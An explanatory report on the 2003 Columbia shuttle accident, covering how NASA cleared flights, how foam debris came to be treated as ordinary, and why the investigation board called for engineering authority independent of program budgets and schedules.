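# NASA's Independent Technical Authority After the Columbia Accident

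## The Columbia accident and how NASA cleared a shuttle to fly

At NASA, technical authority is the power to set the technical requirements that a spacecraft must meet and to approve or refuse exceptions to them. The people who hold it work outside the chain of command of the program, the organization that builds or flies a system and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. NASA set up its first version, the Independent Technical Authority, after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Until then, the shuttle program had both kept the schedule and decided which requirements a flight did not have to meet.

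### The accident

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of an orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew, often called "the shuttle" itself), a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and two solid rocket boosters. About an inch of insulating foam covered the tank to keep the propellants cold and stop ice from forming on the outside. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a graphite-based material, protected the front edges of the orbiter's wings, which met air at close to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit during re-entry.

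Columbia lifted off from Florida at 10:39 a.m. on January 16, 2003, on science mission STS-107. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch, near the struts that hold the orbiter's nose to the tank, and hit the front edge of the left wing 0.2 seconds later. The piece was roughly two feet long and at least a foot wide, and it struck at a relative speed of between 416 and 573 miles an hour. Nobody saw the strike as it happened, but analysts found it on film the next day. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit but did not get them.

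The mission met all its objectives. On the morning of February 1, Columbia entered the atmosphere at 8:44 with a hole in its left wing. Air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees got in behind the panels and melted the aluminum structure. The first abnormal reading came four and a half minutes after entry, but it went only to a recorder on board. Controllers in Houston got their first hint at 8:54, when four temperature sensors in the left wing dropped out within a few seconds of one another. The commander's last transmission broke off mid-word at 8:59. Less than a minute later, people on the ground were filming the breakup, 16 minutes before the scheduled landing.

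Separate analyses of the aerodynamics, heating, sensor record, images and wreckage all implicated the foam. Searchers recovered about 38 percent of the orbiter, in some 84,000 pieces.

### Who answered to whom

Sean O'Keefe, then the Administrator, ran NASA from its headquarters in Washington. An associate administrator under him was in charge of human space flight, with a deputy who oversaw both the shuttle and the International Space Station. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, reported to that deputy. His office in Houston was responsible for all aspects of developing, supporting and flying the shuttle.

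The work took place at NASA's field centers, which supply buildings, laboratories and staff. Johnson Space Center in Houston housed the program office and Mission Control. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled and launched the shuttle. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the tank, the boosters and the main engines. Some lines of authority ran between centers; the shuttle office at Marshall, for example, belonged to the program office at Johnson. Contractors did most of the hands-on work. United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with more than 10,000 employees, ran the shuttle's daily operations. Lockheed Martin also built the tank, and Boeing supplied engineering for the orbiter.

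Two senior officials at headquarters, chief engineer Theron Bradley Jr. and Bryan O'Connor, were outside the program's chain of command. O'Connor headed Safety and Mission Assurance, the organization that checks whether safety requirements have been met. NASA had created that headquarters office after the shuttle Challenger and its crew were lost during launch in 1986. O'Connor's office set policy, gave advice and signed off on each flight, but it did not command the shuttle's safety staff, whose funding came largely from the program. The program manager, who had overall responsibility for shuttle safety, had a safety staff of one.

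### From a requirement to a launch

The process of clearing a shuttle to fly began with requirements written years before any launch. One that bears directly on the accident prohibited debris from coming off the critical zone of the external tank, on the pad or during ascent, except for a little material worn away by normal heating. Another, for the orbiter's heat protection, was based on the assumption that only tiny particles would ever hit it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no mission had met the debris requirements.

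NASA had several ways to fly a shuttle that did not meet a stated requirement, and the most formal was a waiver. NASA's Critical Items List contained 5,396 hazards, including 4,222 in which the failure of a component could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. About three-quarters of those 4,222 (3,233) had waivers because NASA had found no way to redesign or replace the part. Such a waiver can be sensible, since some parts of a rocket have no possible backup. But more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, and a list with thousands of exceptions gives managers little help in identifying which ones have become more dangerous.

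A hazard report describes a condition that threatens the safe operation of the shuttle. The program or a contractor wrote it, and managers used it to judge the risk and to justify flying. Before each mission, the contractors and centers reviewed the existing reports to confirm that they were current and technically correct. Investigators later found that many reports relied on words such as "believed" or on the argument that earlier flights had returned safely. The procedure also had a gap, because it called for a new review of the hazard analysis after a design change but not after an unexpected event in flight.

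The shuttle program had a separate process for anomalies in flight, which are events or readings that depart from what the design calls for. A committee chaired by the shuttle program manager could declare one an "In-Flight Anomaly". Before the next launch, a specific NASA organization then had to fix the problem or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. In October 2002, after foam had come off the same part of the tank on another flight, the committee assigned a less binding "action" instead, so the rules did not require anyone to raise the matter at the review for STS-107.

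The program sorted known problems with a small vocabulary:

- "In family" meant that NASA had seen the problem before, had analyzed it and believed it understood it. "Out of family" meant that it was new, or outside the expected range.
- "Accepted risk" meant that a threat was real and NASA could not eliminate it entirely, but that managers thought it unlikely to recur and tolerable.
- "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle at all.

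An accepted risk is still a risk, and someone must take responsibility for it, whereas a problem that is not a safety-of-flight issue is treated as a maintenance matter. The Board concluded that managers had confused the two in the case of foam.

All of this fed into a series of meetings in the last weeks before launch. For STS-107 they ran as follows.

| Date | Meeting | Chair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
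| December 18, 2002 | Launch Readiness Review | Kennedy's director of shuttle processing | Preparations continue toward January 16 |
| January 9, 2003 | Flight Readiness Review | Headquarters' associate administrator for space flight | All organizations ready, one exception open |
| January 14 | Mission Management Team | Acting manager of launch integration | Exception stays open for more test data |
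| January 15 | Mission Management Team | Same | All organizations ready |
| January 16, 12:10 a.m. | Mission Management Team, before fueling | Same | Waiver of a strength requirement |
| January 16, last minutes of the countdown | Launch poll | Same | All "go" |

The Flight Readiness Review was the formal meeting at which each responsible organization said whether it was ready to fly. It usually took place about two weeks before launch. For one flight in the spring of 2001, NASA filed separate presentations from the tank, booster and engine projects, ground operations, Safety and Mission Assurance, and the team that would ferry the orbiter home if it landed elsewhere. Each group presented a summary. At the review for the last shuttle flight, the systems engineering office summarized all of its flight preparation on one page, and the disposition of "waivers, deviations, and exceptions" was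 one line among several (NASA, 2011).

After the review, the responsible officials signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness. By signing, they confirmed that their organizations had finished their preparatory work and agreed to accept the residual risk, the risk left after all planned fixes and controls. Unfinished work was listed on the certificate as an exception, to be closed at a later meeting. STS-107 had one exception, for tests on a joint assembly after NASA had found a crack in one such assembly. The certificate remained in use after the shuttle program ended. NASA's later plan for certifying crewed commercial spacecraft has headings for endorsement, approval, exceptions and formal dissents, the procedure for taking an unresolved disagreement to higher management.

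The official who chaired the Flight Readiness Review was also the shuttle program's superior at headquarters, so the person who weighed the evidence for flying was also accountable for getting the shuttle flown. This dual role did not invalidate the review. The signature from Safety and Mission Assurance was supposed to be the outside check, but its value depended on how much O'Connor's staff could find out independently of the program.

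The Mission Management Team took control two days before launch and kept it until landing. Its members were managers from engineering, flight operations, the contract office and the shuttle safety office. The team dealt with problems beyond the authority of the launch director in Florida or the flight director in Houston. Its chair reported to the shuttle program manager.

One decision by this team shows that the power to waive requirements lay with the shuttle program. Shortly before the launch, tests had shown that metal in the rings joining the boosters to the external tank was weaker than the specification allowed. The rings had to have a safety factor of 1.4, meaning they had to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load NASA expected them to carry. The question first came before the team just after midnight on January 16, some ten hours before liftoff. The chair, a program official, lowered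 the required factor to 1.25 for this flight based on an analysis of the expected loads, and nobody outside the program had to agree. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the briefing was "cursory", there was no full technical review, and the change was made to accommodate the launch schedule. The rings held and had no part in the accident.

Once Columbia was in orbit, the same team met in Houston under a different program manager. Engineers in a support room, the Mission Evaluation Room, analyzed technical problems, and the head of that room presented the results to the team. The team received the engineers' analysis of the foam strike as a short verbal summary without data, and classed any damage as something to repair after landing.

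### The Board

O'Keefe activated an investigation board at 10:30 a.m. on February 1, about an hour and a quarter after Columbia should have landed. He could act quickly because NASA had written a contingency plan after the Challenger accident. The plan reserved seven seats for the holders of particular posts, among them the safety chiefs of the Air Force and the Navy, the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration, and one NASA official from outside the mission. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the group. Five more members joined over the next month, bringing the total to 13. They included the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the space historian John Logsdon, and Sally Ride, the first American woman in space, who had also served on the Challenger commission. The group renamed itself the Columbia Accident Investigation Board ("the Board").

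The Board's first dispute was over its independence. The members thought the charter NASA had given them left them too close to the agency, and O'Keefe signed a new one on February 18. The new charter gave the Board its own staff, budget and records, let the chair appoint further members, and allowed minority reports. A week later Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove the managers who had run STS-107 from supporting the investigation. O'Connor and Bradley, who had been assisting the Board as non-voting participants, returned to their regular jobs at about the same time. The Board also moved its files from a NASA computer system to a server that the Justice Department managed.

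The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's investigation was never completely separate from NASA. According to the Board's *Executive Summary*, some 400 NASA engineers worked alongside a staff of more than 120. The Board had little choice, since few people outside NASA and its contractors knew the shuttle well enough. It therefore formed an internal team of technical experts, led by a Navy nuclear engineer, who advised on which NASA analyses needed checking and ran their own tests where necessary.

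For the organizational half of its work, the Board relied heavily on more than 200 interviews. Like military safety investigations, it promised witnesses confidentiality and did not put them under oath, reasoning that people who fear for their jobs will not talk about their own mistakes or their employer's. This probably made the testimony franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking some of the evidence behind the harshest findings about NASA's culture. Much of the rest of that evidence, including e-mails, meeting records and briefing slides, has been published.

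The Board worked for nearly seven months and published its report in August 2003. Its main conclusion was that NASA's management of the shuttle was "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". The members had considered identifying only the broken part, but rejected this because they thought the same organization would miss the next warning.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Most of those 15 concern hardware, inspection and cameras, such as stopping the tank from shedding foam, photographing every ascent properly, and finding a way to inspect and repair the heat protection in orbit. Another recommendation called for an independent engineering authority with control over requirements and waivers, but NASA had to produce only a detailed plan for creating it before the next launch.

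## Schedule pressure and the burden of proof

Schedule pressure is the effect of a deadline on how people judge whether work is finished and whether a problem is worth stopping for. Even a manager who sincerely puts safety first may find an argument for flying more convincing when a launch is six weeks away. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that aggressive schedules were often a sign of a healthy institution, as long as somebody watched their effect on safety.

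Schedule pressure differs from an order to cut corners, in which a superior knowingly tells staff to skip a required step. The Board reported no order to ignore the foam. Schedule pressure also differs from what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. This can happen without a deadline, because a known defect looks more ordinary each time a shuttle comes home safely with it.

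### How foam became ordinary

NASA got used to debris over more than twenty years. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. In 1983, a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand at the point where the struts from the orbiter's nose meet the tank. NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly and closed it before the next flight because technicians had repaired the tiles, but the paperwork did not mention correcting the foam.

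After another large piece came off the same ramp in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another declared that the foam was not a safety issue. The left ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures to tell. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the Board asked it to review the film again.

The most serious warning came in December 1988, when debris, probably from a booster's nose cap, knocked a tile off Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. The orbiter landed with 707 dents. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and the commander told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

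### The February 2004 date

NASA had scheduled the launch of Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, for February 19, 2004. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2003, Representative Jerry Costello said that this milestone had not existed before 2001, when the administration scaled the station back and cut its planned crew from seven to three. The station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing their support for enlarging the station later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called delivery by that date "an artificial requirement", although by all accounts the date was achievable when NASA first approved it.

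By the summer of 2002, it was doubtful that NASA could meet its station launch target of February 19, 2004. Technical problems found on Discovery had grounded the whole fleet. Station missions had to fly in a fixed order, so one late flight delayed every one after it. To meet the target, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers decided to convert Columbia for station work as soon as it returned from STS-107. They also planned work over the winter holidays and reduced some testing. Even so, a chart they showed Administrator Sean O'Keefe in December 2002 gave the most probable launch date as March 19 to April 19, followed by the line "Program Target Remains 2/19/04".

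Headquarters regularly reminded managers of the Node 2 launch date, February 19, 2004. The shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the number of spare days left before the launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Employees found it amusing because they did not think anyone could meet the deadline.

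When the Board asked whether there was undue pressure, various senior managers answered with a definite no. Workers in both programs disagreed, and some had begun to worry about safety. One worker told the Board that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does." The Board thought the weight of the evidence favored the workers. Both groups may have been describing their own experience accurately, though, because a deadline puts less pressure on people who can change it. According to Costello, Board chairman Harold Gehman had told the committee a week earlier that managers saw the deadline as flexible, while workers got the message that it was not.

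### The foam decisions of October 2002

STS-112 lifted off on October 7, 2002. Thirty-three seconds later, a piece of the left bipod ramp, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, came off and gouged the insulation on a ring that joined a booster to the tank. The analysts who reviewed the launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore's committee instead assigned a less strict "action", telling the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5. That deadline fell after the next flight, STS-113, which was due to launch on November 10. It later slipped until after STS-107 as well.

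The Columbia Accident Investigation Board probably overstated the case when it called it unprecedented to schedule two flights before the tank project reported back. By the Board's own account, NASA first launched with a foam anomaly still open in 1992, and after heavy foam loss in 1997 it flew nine missions while the tank project tried out fixes. The change in 2002 was that NASA did not declare an anomaly, although it had done so every previous time it noticed foam missing from the ramp.

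At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on October 31, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying on two slides. He argued that foam had not caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the design and process had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the risk was no higher than before. The claim about the design was wrong, and the claim about the risk was not reassuring because it meant only that the next tank was as likely to shed foam as the last one.

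The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on. Its sample of 61 flights left out three known earlier foam losses, and the office treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had ever seen foam come off the right one. A 1 percent risk per flight gives about a 2 percent chance of at least one foam loss in the next two flights, compared with 19 percent at the Board's rate of roughly 10 percent per flight.

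Bryan O'Connor, the head of Safety and Mission Assurance, challenged the tank project's reasoning. One engineering manager recalled in an e-mail that the presenters had been "severely wire brushed". The participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". This was a more honest label, but officials still signed the certificate, and nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard report. The later review for STS-107 did not address the foam.

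On January 21, 2003, five days after Columbia's launch, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during the flight, reread Smelser's slides. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to Dittemore. Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the argument there. Ham was also due to help manage the launch of the next mission, STS-114, and the Board concluded that her interest in the slides was mostly about that launch. But an argument too weak to justify launching STS-114 was also a poor reason for confidence in Columbia, which was already in orbit.

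### The requests for pictures

No ground camera had a clear view of the impact, but the military could photograph an orbiter in space. In the two weeks after launch, people at several levels of NASA and its contractors suggested asking the military for help.

| Date | Who raised it | With whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale called a military representative on January 22 |
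| January 21 | Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called a military support office |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, for the engineers analyzing the strike | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson | Shack passed on word that the orbiter office was not asking for images |
| January 22 | Mike Card of the headquarters safety office | Bryan O'Connor | O'Connor deferred to shuttle managers |
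| January 23 | Two mission operations staff, after one had spoken to Rocha | Leroy Cain, a flight director | Cain asked a colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
| January 29 | Mike Card | William Readdy, associate administrator for space flight | Readdy agreed, but only at low priority; nobody took pictures |

On the morning of January 22, the calls by Hale and Austin led the military to begin working out how to photograph Columbia. Austin then told Ham, who asked several senior managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. All said no. At 8:30, about 90 minutes after the request was made, a NASA liaison officer withdrew it and told the military that NASA had found its own resources.

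Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the group of NASA and contractor engineers that Rocha helped lead, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures. According to notes the Board obtained, she said the matter was closed because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it." She was also concerned that experiments would have to stop while Columbia turned its wing toward the cameras. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military pictures could show, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

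The engineers thought the refusal was a response to Rocha's request, although it was partly a response to the earlier ones. A contractor manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what the term meant, most shrugged. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague. He did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

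The team's standing was also unclear. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, a NASA official described it as a normal problem-solving group that answered to the Mission Evaluation Room. It nominally did, but the Board found that managers never gave the team the formal status that would have brought it under the program's written procedures, and that the only guidance they gave it was a due date of January 24.

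### A calculation in place of a photograph

Without pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage. They used Crater, an equation that dates from the Apollo program, when engineers needed to predict the damage from tiny meteoroids. NASA had adapted it for debris hitting shuttle tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam, V is its speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments with projectiles of at most three cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as much. Engineers had validated the equation for foam of that speed and density, but at six inches thick it was three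 times over the limit.

The Crater equation predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the equation had overstated the damage in tests with small pieces, and because it ignored the tile's denser bottom layer. A similar equation for the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, calibrated with ice, predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario in which foam hit those panels, the angle was 21 degrees. The engineers discounted that too, reasoning that foam is less dense than ice. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced Boeing group in California.

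The team could have treated either result as a reason to insist on pictures, but it concluded that its analysis, despite its limits, did not show a safety-of-flight issue. It presented the work at 7 a.m. on January 24 to Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers attended that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, McCormack gave the Mission Management Team a short summary without the team's charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty in all this", but Ham asked whether the damage meant anything more than replacing tiles after landing. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

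### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. NASA usually required proof that a shuttle was safe. Under that rule, engineers who lack a necessary photograph cannot yet show that the shuttle is safe, so managers have a reason to get the photograph. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers reversed the rule during STS-107, so that engineers "had to produce evidence that the system was unsafe". Under the reversed rule, engineers who lack the photograph have failed to make their case. The STS-107 engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show it.

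The October review had involved a similar reversal of the burden of proof. Smelser's slides presented the lack of "safety of flight" damage from foam in 112 flights as evidence that the next flight would be safe, but no engineering analysis supported that conclusion.

Before a launch, NASA can keep a shuttle on the ground if no one can prove it is safe to fly. Columbia was already in orbit and had to come down at some point, so a strict burden of proof could only affect how hard NASA looked for damage and prepared for it. Managers mentioned the staff effort and interrupted experiments this would involve. These drawbacks were small compared with the possible loss of a crew, but they were certain and immediate, while the danger was still disputed.

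NASA had received this criticism before. In 1986, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had made a contractor prove that launching was unsafe. At the 2003 U.S. House hearing, O'Keefe said he had taken to heart the need to shift the burden of proof back, and that this would require new processes as well as attention from management.

### Did the schedule override the engineers?

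The Board was definite that managers worried during the flight about what the foam strike might do to the launch schedule. In its formal findings, it wrote only that the countdown to Node 2 "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about STS-112. It went further in the introduction to its chapter on decision making, where it wrote that engineers' concerns "were defeated by" management's belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter, and also by the need to keep on schedule. Accounts of the accident often go further still and say that schedule pressure overrode engineering concerns.

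There is strong evidence of schedule pressure, including NASA's own charts, e-mails and staffing plans, but the link between that pressure and particular foam decisions is mostly inference. STS-113 had to fly by early December to bring the station crew home within its 180-day limit, and a delay would also have made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The Board wrote that both goals were "surely in the back of managers' minds" at the October review. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what people were thinking. The recorded reasons for dropping the request for pictures do not include Node 2.

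The engineers wanted pictures of the wing but accepted the conclusion they had reached without them, so "overrode" is also misleading in implying that they held to a firm warning until someone dismissed it. On January 26, Rocha reported that the last case in the analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a group of Johnson engineers, including Rocha, all agreed, although most structural engineers at the center still wanted to see the wing.

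Past success, rather than schedule pressure, best explains the belief that foam was harmless, which was well established before anyone chose a date for Node 2. Gehman told the House committee that the Board had searched more than 50 earlier reviews and investigations of NASA, and that none had identified foam as a danger to the shuttle. Those reviewers had no launch deadline to meet, so a deadline is unlikely to be why they missed the danger.

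Organizational barriers better explain why the requests for pictures failed. The engineers sent their request through Johnson's engineering directorate instead of the mission channel, so managers saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The Mission Management Team met only five times in 16 days, although the rules called for daily meetings.

Rank and reputation mattered too. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom shuttle managers regarded as their tile expert, assured them that any damage would be a repair job. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and managers did not seek another opinion. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they had feared ridicule from peers and managers if they spoke up.

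Schedule pressure is most useful for explaining the timing. NASA first downgraded a foam loss from the ramp just as the last spare days in its schedule were running out. But this is a single case, and NASA had been taking foam less seriously for years, so it might have done the same without the deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressures among the organizational causes of the accident, along with tight resources, reliance on past success, barriers to communication and an informal chain of command, but did not rank them.

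The Board recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether deadlines were adding risk. Doing so in October 2002 might have given managers time to wait for the tank project's answer. It would have helped the engineers less on January 22, 2003, when managers wanted to know who had a requirement for the pictures.

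## Why the Board wanted engineering authority separated from program money

The managers who judged the foam tolerable in October 2002 also had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, thought no single office should have both jobs. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), he explained that the shuttle program controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements, the waivers and safety, so it could trade any one of them for another. If its superiors put the schedule first, it could give up a safety upgrade to stay on time. Gehman said this system was excellent for knowing "whom to blame if something goes wrong", but not for maximizing safety.

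The Board wanted to hand the requirements to engineers who were independent of the program. Independence depends on who pays the reviewers, who commands them, and whether they have the data and skill to disagree. A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways and not the others. Safety chief Bryan O'Connor did not answer to the program when he challenged the case for flying in October 2002, but his office's estimate of the foam risk was flawed, so he had no better analysis than the program's.

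The owner of a requirement writes it and decides when a program may depart from it, while an auditor checks whether the hardware and paperwork match what the owner has approved. Anyone auditing the booster rings on Columbia's last flight would have found no violation, because a waiver permitted metal weaker than the specification allowed. Only the shuttle program, which owned the requirement, could have refused the waiver.

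### Safety staff inside the program

The shuttle program bought safety work from NASA's field centers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a program's budget affected how much safety it could "buy", and the program decided how much it needed. Safety managers who raised an objection that would be expensive to address had to raise it with the program that was paying for their work. The Board thought that cost and schedule pressures could "easily and unintentionally" influence safety discussions under this arrangement.

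Lines of command also overlapped. At Johnson Space Center, the chief of the safety office's shuttle division held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters. The chief was the shuttle program's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters. That review was meant to inform O'Connor of any safety concerns in time for the Flight Readiness Review, so the chief had to give O'Connor an independent assessment of the chief's own work. The program did not officially recognize the review. NASA's inspector general had reported in March 2001 that the chief's responsibilities were nearly identical to those of another shuttle manager. At Kennedy Space Center, safety and quality staff belonged to the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, and the Board feared they would become too "familiar" with the work they inspected.

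Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. In meetings, they could either rubber-stamp the program's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. NASA had let much of its in-house expertise go as it handed work to contractors. Inspections that government employees had to perform themselves fell from more than 40,000 in the early 1990s to about 8,500 in 2003, according to Gehman's written answers to the House Committee on Science. From 2001, the program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards across the whole shuttle and required analysis only within each subsystem. Analyzing each subsystem separately can miss hazards such as foam that leaves the tank and hits the orbiter.

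The program's decisions even affected the data available to engineers. NASA's problem-reporting database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies. Anyone searching it for a trend would have missed the foam loss on STS-112 in October 2002, because managers had not declared it one.

During Columbia's flight, safety staff took part in the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "largely silent" in all three, and blamed their lack of capability and resources independent of the program. That is probably part of the explanation, but engineers without a safety role also kept their doubts within local channels, and people in the Mission Management Team felt pressure to speak briefly and only about their own specialties. Money from headquarters would not necessarily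 have made people there more willing to speak up.

Waivers had accumulated under this arrangement. Of the 3,233 waivers for items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, at least 1,160 had gone ten years without a review. In 1988, a committee reviewing shuttle risk management after the Challenger accident had already found that NASA had few formal or consistent criteria for granting waivers, and that the reasons for keeping risky parts seemed biased toward proving the design safe.

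The missing reviews are more troubling than the number of waivers, because the shuttles were aging and a judgment made in 1992 might no longer have been right by 2003. Gehman told the House committee that the Board had looked for other dangers like foam that NASA had waived, and had found about half a dozen. He mentioned the testing of bolt catchers, which trap pieces of the bolts when the boosters separate from the tank.

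### Warnings before 2003

Outside reviewers had been telling NASA for 17 years that its safety staff were not independent enough. In 1986, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident recommended a safety office whose head would report to the Administrator and have "direct authority" for safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but did not give its head direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on programs and centers for money. In the same reorganization, NASA abolished the post of chief engineer, which it later restored.

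In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the safety offices at NASA's centers "were not entirely independent" because most of their funds came from the activities they oversaw. It also suggested that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would solve the problem. NASA had still not introduced central funding when Columbia was lost.

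In 1999, after several close calls, NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Henry McDonald. The team found that the safety organization was not independent enough and that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. The team wanted the safety organization to be an independent oversight body again, not simply a "safety auditor".

Not all outside reviewers were alarmed. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire to advise NASA on safety. In 1996, the panel reviewed the contract that handed the shuttle's daily operations to a single company and concluded that the effort to streamline the program had not created unacceptable risks.

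Gehman thought it unfair to say NASA had ignored McDonald's team, because NASA had followed up on some of the team's recommendations. In his written answers, he said NASA resisted outside reviews because it thought it knew better, money was short, the schedule was tight, and managers had been replacing engineers in its leadership.

In 2002, a task force studying which shuttle work NASA could open to competition suggested a change that went beyond funding and reporting lines. The 14-member group, supported by the RAND Corporation, proposed a separate safety organization that would hold one of "three keys" to the Certificate of Flight Readiness. NASA and the operating contractor would hold the other two. A launch would need all three, so the safety organization could stop any flight.

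The Board did not consider the third key "a perfect solution", but it wrote that an independent function should have the authority to shut down flight preparations, or to intervene after launch if something went wrong. The *House Science Committee Hearing Charter* (2003), a briefing paper for a later hearing, attributes that wording to the task force, but the Board's own report presents it as the Board's opinion.

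### Three organizations with better records

The Board compared NASA with three organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. Two belonged to the Navy, and the third was a nonprofit company that worked for the Air Force.

The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, two months after Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The likely cause was a leaking pipe joint. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

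SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Program managers look after cost and schedule. A separate technical authority, which Sullivan headed, writes the requirements and approves any departures from them, and a third office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the program manager presents the evidence for its safety to representatives of the other two offices. Any of the three can stop the certification until they resolve an issue. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

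Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear propulsion plants on Navy ships, from design to disposal. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented it, like SUBSAFE, as an organization where program managers did not hold technical or funding authority over safety matters.

Its director described it differently in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2003), telling Congress that safety was "mainstreamed" and was not the job of "a segregated safety department". Bowman was responsible for procurement and fiscal management as well as reactor safety, so one person oversaw both the money and the engineering. The staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then looked for one that fitted the cost and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for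 it. The director also had unusual protection because, by law, the post carries four-star rank and an eight-year term.

Naval Reactors is independent of the fleet that operates the ships, but it does not separate engineering authority from program money. It therefore supports only part of the Board's argument. It may show that a technically trained director with a secure job can handle both. Bowman also quoted the program's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had warned that trying to pick one aspect of the program as the key would not work.

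The Aerospace Corporation checks whether rockets carrying military satellites are ready to launch. Johnson (2003), the vice president in charge of this work, described it in his testimony, *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*. The company had about 3,450 employees, including 2,400 scientists and engineers. These specialists followed a rocket from early design to flight, ran their own computer models to check the contractors' results, and processed the flight data themselves. Before each launch, the company sent the Air Force a letter on the rocket's readiness. Its engineers required a positive demonstration that the rocket was fit to fly. Shuttle managers had reversed this rule during Columbia's mission.

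The Board reported that Air Force rockets, with the Aerospace Corporation's involvement, had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. The figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum in September 2002, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. The Board gave no launch counts or dates with them. Military and commercial launches may also have differed in the age of the rocket designs and the money spent on each flight, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to independent checking.

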